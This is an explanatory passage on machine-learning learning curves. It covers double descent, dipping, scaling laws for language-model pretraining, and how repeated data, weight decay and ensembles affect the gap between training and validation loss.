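For a neural network, the number of parameters doesn't show where the peak will be. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero (they used a cutoff of 10%). This number depends on the labels and the length of training as well as the network. They propose that unusual behaviour occurs when it is close to the size of the training set, but they have no formula for how close.

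Researchers trained image classifiers of many widths, often after replacing 5% to 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Test error peaked near the smallest width at which the networks could fit the training set. Without the wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 became a plateau. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked even with the original labels.

A larger training set lowers the error of most models, but fitting it takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models. A model that was well past the peak can end up on it. For this reason, some medium-sized networks that translated German into English had a higher test loss with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled at some model sizes, and four times the data gave no improvement.

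Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as one network trains for longer. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues attribute this to effective complexity increasing with training time. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that parts of the network learn at different speeds, each with its own bias-variance tradeoff, and that these tradeoffs can add up to an error curve with two low points. When they adjusted the step sizes of different layers in two convolutional networks, the second low point disappeared and early stopping worked better.

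The peak seems to be mostly variance, since averaging several networks helps most there. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every training label replaced by a random one. The best possible log loss is then 2.30, which a network gets by giving all ten classes the same probability. At one width near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.66, while the averaged predictions of eight specially trained networks had a loss of 2.30.

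The special training also added noise to each update and pulled the weights towards zero, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging ordinary networks also helped, though. When Cheng and Spiegel randomised only 20% of the labels, the error of single networks rose between two neighbouring widths near the peak, but the error of averages of 32 or more networks did not.

### Removing the peak

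Regularisation can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved this for linear regression with independent, normally distributed features of equal variance. In the example with 1,000 features, the best ridge penalty on the total loss is 10 for every training set size. The excess error is then the average over training sets of

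the sum of 0.01/(γ² + 10) over all 1,000 directions

where γ measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Without a penalty, noise alone contributes 0.01/γ² in every direction the data cover, which is enormous when γ is close to zero. With the penalty, no direction can contribute more than 0.001. Adding an example never lowers any of the γ values, when they are listed in order of size, so the expected error can't rise.

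| Training examples | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty makes almost no difference at 500 or 2,000 examples but cuts the error at 990 by a factor of ten.

The proof doesn't extend to all data. In a counterexample from the same paper, 98% of examples have only the first of two features, and their label is always 1. The other 2% have only the second feature, and their label is 20 or −20 at random. The lowest possible expected error is therefore 0.02 × 20² = 8. With the best penalty for each training set size, ridge regression has an error of less than 8.157 with one example but more than 8.179 with two. A training set with two examples can contain both features, and ridge regression must apply the same penalty to both,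 even though the first needs a weak penalty and the second a strong one.

Features with different variances can also produce more than one peak in the error. When Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues gave 15 of 30 features ten times the variance of the rest, the error of unpenalised regression peaked near 15 and 30 examples. A tuned penalty removed both peaks. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that mixing data from different sources can create several peaks even without noise in the labels.

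The evidence for neural networks is experimental. The test error of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 fell almost steadily as the networks got larger, when each size used its best weight decay. Early stopping usually has a similar effect, because training ends before the network fits its training data and reaches the peak. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues saw no case in which more data hurt a network whose training was stopped at the best time. In one experiment, though, test error still peaked as model size increased, even with early stopping.

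Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case with little practical relevance. They don't expect it to appear with the usual regularisation, and they note that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Their argument is strong when applied to large, well-regularised networks, but weaker for linear methods fitted without a penalty to a few hundred examples, where error peaks do appear in ordinary datasets.

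### When the error rises and stays high

After a peak, enough additional data will bring the error back down. In dipping, the error may fall at first, but then it rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data.

More data can raise the error of a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training inputs of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closer average. Suppose there is one input and two equally common classes. The input is always 0 for class A. For class B, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −99 in the other 10%. A boundary at 0.5 misclassifies only the examples at −99, for an error of 5%.

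With one training example per class, the example from class B is usually at 1, which puts the boundary at 0.5. But a single example at −99 among the first fifty from class B pulls that class's average below zero. The classifier then assigns everything at 1 to class A, and its error is 45%.

| Training examples per class | Expected error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 31% |
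| 20 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 45% |

With one example per class, the training error is zero and the expected validation error is 9%. This gap looks like high variance, but adding more data, the usual remedy, would make the expected validation error five times as large.

Loog and Viering identify two conditions essential for dipping. The set of models must be wrong for the problem, and training must optimise something other than the measure used to evaluate the model. Both hold here. One boundary can't separate class A from class B, because B lies on both sides of A, and the centroids minimise squared distances instead of mistakes. Choosing the boundary with the fewest training mistakes would give an error close to 5% with enough data. Allowing two boundaries could bring the error to zero.

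The second condition is common, since most classifiers don't minimise their error rate directly. Regularisation doesn't necessarily help. Viering, Mey and Loog found that tuning a ridge penalty on validation data removed peaking but not dipping (*Making Learners (More) Monotone*, 2019).

Loog, Viering and Mey proved that the error of several standard models can also rise for a while as the training set grows, even when training minimises exactly the loss being measured. *Explaining two strange learning curves* attributes one such rise, in a regression problem, to a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data, which makes the variance grow with the training set.

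More data can also raise the error when the starting guess happens to be right. Loog and Viering give the example of estimating the probability that a fair coin lands heads, starting from a guess of 1/2. This guess is exactly right and has a log loss of 0.69. After one flip, a standard Bayesian estimate moves to 1/3 or 2/3, and the expected loss rises to 0.75. The loss returns to 0.69 only gradually with more flips. A weight penalty can have the same effect if the true weights happen to be close to zero.

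### How often learning curves misbehave

LCDB 1.1, the database of learning curves by Yan, Mohr and Viering, shows how common these problems are on real data. It covers tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Its training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time, and these small steps make narrow peaks easier to detect.

Yan and colleagues called a curve ill-behaved if it was significantly non-monotone (the error rose somewhere) or non-convex (the error fell faster after an earlier slowdown or rise). To test for a rise, they found the largest increase in error between any two training set sizes and corrected for the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so an increase would count only if chance alone would produce it less than about once in 24,000 times.

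On 72 carefully selected datasets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved, but the error rose significantly with more data in slightly fewer of them, 11.1%. In separate tests, 4.4% of the curves had a peak and 7.1% had a dip. A curve counted as having a dip if its error at the largest training set was significantly above an earlier value, and some of these curves might recover with more data.

The rate depended heavily on the method. The table shows selected results from the later version of the database, for which Yan and colleagues used all 265 datasets without rescaling the inputs.

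| Method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Simple neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet, a neural network for tables | 74.3% |

Linear discriminant analysis models the classes as clouds of points that all have the same shape, and it inverts a matrix describing that shape. Its error peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of features, as in the minimum-norm example. The sigmoid support vector machine mostly showed dipping. Some of the neural network's peaks came from how the batch size divided into the training set size.

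Yan and colleagues ran all of the methods with default settings and didn't test whether tuning would help, so their results may not hold for tuned methods. The right kind of input rescaling removed most of the problems for the ridge classifier and the simple neural network, but rescaling did little for most other methods.

Ill-behaved curves are also harder to describe with a formula. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger for curves that rose than for those that didn't. Forecasts of the benefit of more data are therefore least reliable for the methods at the bottom of the table.

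A simple precaution is to keep the old model until a new one, trained on more data, does better on validation examples. Viering, Mey and Loog turned this into a procedure that switches only when the improvement is statistically significant. If the significance level is α, the chance of never switching to a worse model in r rounds is at least (1 − α)^r. With a level of 5% and 40 rounds, the guaranteed chance is only 13%, and raising it to 95% would take a level of about 0.13%. In practice, under 1% of the procedure's decisions on handwritten digits raised the error, much better than the guarantee at the 5% level suggests. With small validation sets and strict significance levels, though, it sometimes kept an old model indefinitely.

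### When more data lower the bias

The bias of the minimum-norm solution falls from 0.81 at 100 examples to 0.01 at 900, because more examples cover more directions. More data also reduce the bias of nearest-neighbour methods when the number of neighbours k is fixed, because the neighbours are closer to the query point. The variance from label noise stays at the noise variance divided by k.

Suppose the true value at x is x², the noise variance is 1, and the training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 100. The model predicts the average of the three nearest training labels. For simplicity, the new examples have the same inputs as the training examples, except for the two endpoints. If the spacing is h, the three neighbours are at x − h, x and x + h. Their true values average x² + 2h²/3, so the bias is 2h²/3.

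| Training examples | Squared bias | Variance | Training error | Validation error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.11 | 0.33 | 7.78 | 8.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.67 |

Doubling the data divides the squared bias by 16 but doesn't change the variance or the gap, which is the reverse of the original rule.

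With 50 examples, the training error is 7.78 and the irreducible error is 1, so Ng's method correctly diagnoses high avoidable bias. More data would still help, although that diagnosis is usually taken to mean it won't. If the target were 2, the team could reach it by collecting 50 more examples. The earlier argument against collecting more data when training error is above the target doesn't apply here, because it assumes that training finds the best fit in a fixed class of models, and a nearest-neighbour method doesn't search for a best fit.

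Reducing the variance requires more neighbours. With 400 examples, the best k is seven, which lowers the sum of squared bias and variance from 0.34 to 0.21. With 1,600 examples, the best k is 19, which lowers the sum from 0.33 to 0.07. If the team raises k as it collects data, but more slowly than the number of examples grows, both bias and variance shrink towards zero.

The spacing between neighbours shrinks much more slowly when there are many input variables. Halving it takes twice the data with one variable, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data with ten.

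Like ridge regression with a fixed penalty on the total loss, other methods also adapt to the amount of data. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each group has five examples makes more and smaller groups as the training set grows, so it can follow finer patterns. If a team enlarges its network as it collects data, its learning curve shows the combined effect of more data and more capacity, and can keep falling long after the curve for a fixed model would have levelled off.

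### When the original rule holds

The conditions given earlier for least squares, such as a fixed class of models and a penalty that keeps pace with the data, are not quite enough. The training set must also be well above the largest size that the model can fit exactly. Training must find the best fit by the same measure that the team uses for validation, or more data can bring the model closer to the wrong target, as in dipping. One model in the class must also be clearly the best, or training may keep switching between equally good ones, as in the earlier example with predictions of +1 and −1.

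Even then, the rule describes where the error ends up with enough data, and it may rise at some steps along the way.

Training error can help show whether a model is past the peak. In the minimum-norm example, training error is less than 1% of validation error at 1,100 examples, but a quarter of it at 2,000. A model with near-zero training error could be on either side of the peak, so its team should try a stronger penalty before paying for more data. Training a few copies on smaller subsets would also show whether validation error has already begun to rise as data is added.

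## What does the gap mean when a language model sees each text once?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers often have so much text that the model goes through it only once. The training and validation losses then stay almost equal throughout, and the loss keeps falling as developers add text. The usual diagnosis is therefore wrong here, because it takes a high loss with no gap as a sign of high bias, which more data can't cure.

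### Why the two losses coincide

Each training step calculates the model's loss on a batch of text before adjusting the weights, so in a single pass, every batch is new to the model when its loss is calculated. If the training and validation texts come from the same source, the training and validation losses therefore both estimate the current model's loss on new text.

In the earlier example of predicting the average price for every house, the expected error after ten houses was 90 on those houses and 110 on new ones. A team that instead logged the error on each house before adding its price to the average would expect an error of 110 on the eleventh house and see no gap, even though the variance is 10 in both cases.

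Running a trained language model over its training text again would measure training error in the usual sense. The gap between that and validation error would probably still be small, because each passage influenced only one of many thousands of updates.

The earlier argument against collecting more data when training error is above the target doesn't apply here, because it assumed that training finds the best possible fit to the training data. A single pass usually stops far short of that. Training and validation loss can both be well above the loss of the best model in the class, so more data could lower validation loss by more than the gap between them.

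### Splitting the loss with a scaling law

Since the gap is uninformative, researchers compare many training runs instead. They vary the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The fit determines the five constants E, A, B, a and b.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced this law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models. Developers had been enlarging their models much faster than their training sets. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate, which led to a rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training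 tokens, and outperformed it.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the law to 245 of the original runs. With the refitted constants, the model term A/N^a and the data term B/D^b are 0.05 and 0.13 for Gopher, and 0.08 and 0.07 for Chinchilla. Gopher was therefore limited mainly by its training data, and a gap close to zero would not have shown this.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, provide a more recent fit. They trained models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on 316 million to 316 billion tokens, and got E = 1.75, A = 500, a = 0.34, B = 710 and b = 0.31. For a model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, the law gives

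1.75 + 0.595 + 0.604 = 2.949

If E were the irreducible error, Ng's subtraction would count the other 1.2 as avoidable bias, even though the law attributes half of that 1.2 to limited data. By the same law, ten times the data would lower the loss to 2.64.

Videau and colleagues also found that simply adding the two terms gives poor predictions when a model is very large or very small for its data. Their alternative has one more constant, k:

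loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Fitting this version to the same runs gives k = 0.31, E = 1.14, A = 5.3 million, a = 0.73, B = 7.1 million and b = 0.63. The table compares the two laws. Its losses are approximate because the published constants are rounded averages over five fits.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, additive law | Loss, coupled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 2.95 | 2.96 |
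| 400 million | 80 billion | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.32 | 2.27 |

For the smaller model, both laws predict that ten times the data would lower the loss by 0.31, which means the model would give the correct next token about 36% more probability on average (geometric mean). Making the model ten times larger instead would lower the loss by 0.32 under the additive law but only 0.21 under the coupled one.

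Under the additive law, extra data helps every model equally, but under the coupled law it helps the larger model more, lowering its loss by 0.48. The coupled law is the better guide here because its average error was 0.7% on three much larger runs that Videau and colleagues had held out, compared with 5.2% for the additive law.

### Are the terms irreducible error, bias and variance?

With unlimited data, the data term disappears, leaving E + A/N^a. The model term therefore resembles approximation error, and the data term resembles estimation error. They resemble bias and variance less closely, because the law doesn't measure how a model's predictions vary across training sets.

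E is a poor estimate of irreducible error. In the fits by Videau and colleagues, it fell from 1.75 to 1.14 when they added k. On another set of runs it fell from 0.45 to 0.03, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, and they don't believe it is. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data couldn't show how much of it was irreducible.

The data term has a different problem. In a single pass, D measures both the amount of text and the length of training, so a model with half as much text also gets half as much training. Its loss may be higher because it has seen less varied text or because its weights are still far from good values (optimisation error), and single-pass runs can't separate these causes.

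### Fresh data and repeated data

Repeating the data separates the two. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, trained pairs of identical image classifiers. One went through 50,000 images 100 times, while the other saw 5 million different images once each. Both therefore processed 5 million images and had the same number of updates. They wrote

test error with repeated data = test error with fresh data + the difference

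For many kinds of network, the difference stayed small until the network with repeated data had almost completely fitted its training set.

Suppose both networks get 12% of new images wrong, and the one with repeated data gets 3% of its training images wrong. Its gap is 9 points, while the network with fresh data has no gap. Ng would diagnose high variance in the network with repeated data and high bias in the one with fresh data, although they are equally good on new images and had the same amount of training. Up to that point, the error depends mainly on how quickly the network learns, not on how many different images it has seen.

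The result is limited because the researchers generated the 5 million images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and real photographs may be more varied. The two errors can also start to differ once the network has fitted its repeated data.

Samuel and Charpentier (2025) made a similar comparison for language models in *Dual-Objective Language Models*. They trained each 470-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, including repeats, but varied the number of passes over the data. Validation loss fell throughout training with four passes over 8 billion tokens, but with 128 passes over about 250 million tokens, it eventually rose in the runs that trained mainly on next-token prediction.

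The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, where 0 is the level of random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Passes | Different tokens | Next-token prediction only | Best mixture of two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | 250 million | 9.4 | 19.1 |

All of these models had the same amount of training, so the low scores at 128 passes must come from having too little distinct text. The last column adds a second task, masked diffusion, in which the model fills in randomly hidden tokens. Each pass hides different tokens, which makes the text harder to memorise. The best mixture used more of this task as repetition increased.

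Samuel and Charpentier found that models trained only on next-token prediction generally didn't overfit with up to about 16 passes, but did with 32 or more. These numbers depend on the model, the data and the regularisation.

### How repetition brings the gap back

From the second pass on, the recorded training loss comes from batches the model has already trained on. Training loss can then fall well below validation loss, and a rising validation loss is a sign of ordinary overfitting.

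In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million parameters for 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of training.

Researchers tried changing the text during training so that the model would rarely train on exactly the same problem twice. Validation always used ordinary text and next-token prediction.

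| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle to the end in half of the sequences | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, usually 1 | 3.870 | 60 |
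| Replace 5%, reverse half, and predict 1 to 5 ahead, usually 1 | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, perhaps because a mask shows where information is missing, while the model must use context to detect a wrong word. Chen and colleagues say that moving the middle to the end gave no benefit, because overfitting began as early as before. But the lowest loss with this method was 0.068 below the baseline.

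Combining methods didn't always help. Replacing 15% of tokens while also predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, worse than either change alone, probably because the wrong tokens destroyed context needed for the longer predictions. The best result of all came from a combination that replaced only 5% of tokens and reversed half of the sequences. It also raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.9%, although scores from such small models are noisy.

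### Heavier weight decay

Chen and colleagues regularised their baseline only lightly, with a weight decay of 0.033. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, show how much this can matter. They limited their models to 200 million tokens but allowed any amount of computation.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for more epochs kept lowering the training loss but eventually raised the validation loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. A team might conclude from these results that the larger model had too much capacity for the data.

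When Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each size, every increase in size now lowered the loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. Their fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual weight decay. Like the best ridge penalty, the best weight decay fell as the amount of data grew.

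*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect with 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, tuning the weight decay along with the other settings lowered the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. The same weight decay lowered the loss of a masked diffusion model from 3.60 to 3.48. Diffusion models lost most of their large apparent advantage in learning from repeated text once both kinds of model had enough regularisation.

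Xu and colleagues then tested whether masking still helps after this tuning. They added a second loss, for next-token prediction on a randomly masked copy of the text. Adding it lowered the validation loss at every model size, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that this helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, masking lowered the loss by 0.105. The methods and datasets differ, but some of that larger gain probably came from masking making up for weak weight decay.

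### What ensembles reveal about variance

Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text, with different starting weights and data orders, and averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, and log loss splits exactly into bias and variance when predictions are averaged this way. The reduction in loss from averaging infinitely many models is therefore the variance due to the starting weights and data order.

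A single tuned model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble was 3.34, which puts this part of the variance at 0.23. Comparing the models' losses would not have revealed it, because the models made different mistakes but were almost equally good overall. Their losses typically differed by only about 0.008 in repeated runs.

Training each model for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the ensemble's estimated loss to 3.27, even though those settings weren't the best for a single model. Averaging can remove much of the extra variance, so the ensemble benefits when each model overfits more. Choosing the models with the smallest gap, or even the lowest individual loss, would have produced a worse ensemble.

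Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, and that their standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. That figure relies on several extrapolations, but they also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which the standard method would need 3.75 times as much data to match. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble.

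### A scaling law for repeated text

When text repeats, a scaling law has to distinguish the number of different tokens, U, from the total number processed. Replacing D with U in the additive law isn't enough, because the law would still predict that increasing U helps models of every size equally. Xu and colleagues trained tuned models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million different tokens, and the increase helped large models more than small ones.

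Their alternative, SoftQ, is

loss = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1 + a)))^(a/r)

where r controls how sharply the main limit changes from model size to data. Like the coupled law for fresh text, it applies an exponent to the sum of the two terms, so the value of more data depends on the size of the model. When Xu and colleagues fitted both laws without the 400-million-token results and then predicted those results, SoftQ had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law.

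For an infinitely large model, the fitted law becomes

loss = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

with U in billions. Going from 100 to 400 million tokens would lower this loss from 3.31 to 2.83. The gain comes with retuning at each data size, so it reflects a better choice of epochs and weight decay as well as more text.

### What to compare instead of the gap

A developer can choose between more text and a larger model by changing one at a time in small runs and comparing the final validation losses. Videau and colleagues found that runs that use little computation are often enough. They varied the amount of text for small models and the model size for short runs, which took about a fifth of the computation of their full set. The coupled law fitted to these runs predicted the three much larger runs with an average error of 1.15%, compared with 14.6% for the additive law.

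Each run needs its own tuning and should finish its learning-rate schedule before it is compared with others. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, strong weight decay made the loss fall more slowly at first, but the loss dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. Someone comparing the runs halfway through would have chosen the wrong setting.

Another option is to compare a model trained once on all the text with one trained twice on a random half of it. Both process the same number of tokens. If their validation losses are about equal, training longer on the existing text may help as much as adding new text. If the model trained on all the text has a clearly lower loss, the variety of the data matters, and collecting more text is more worthwhile than training longer on the same text.

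Predictions far beyond the measured runs need more caution. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the runs. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

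Once training text repeats, a growing gap is again a useful warning of overfitting, especially if validation loss is rising. But the gap doesn't show whether to stop sooner, shrink the model or strengthen the regularisation. Comparing the validation losses of separately tuned runs can show which works best, provided the validation text hasn't leaked into the training data.
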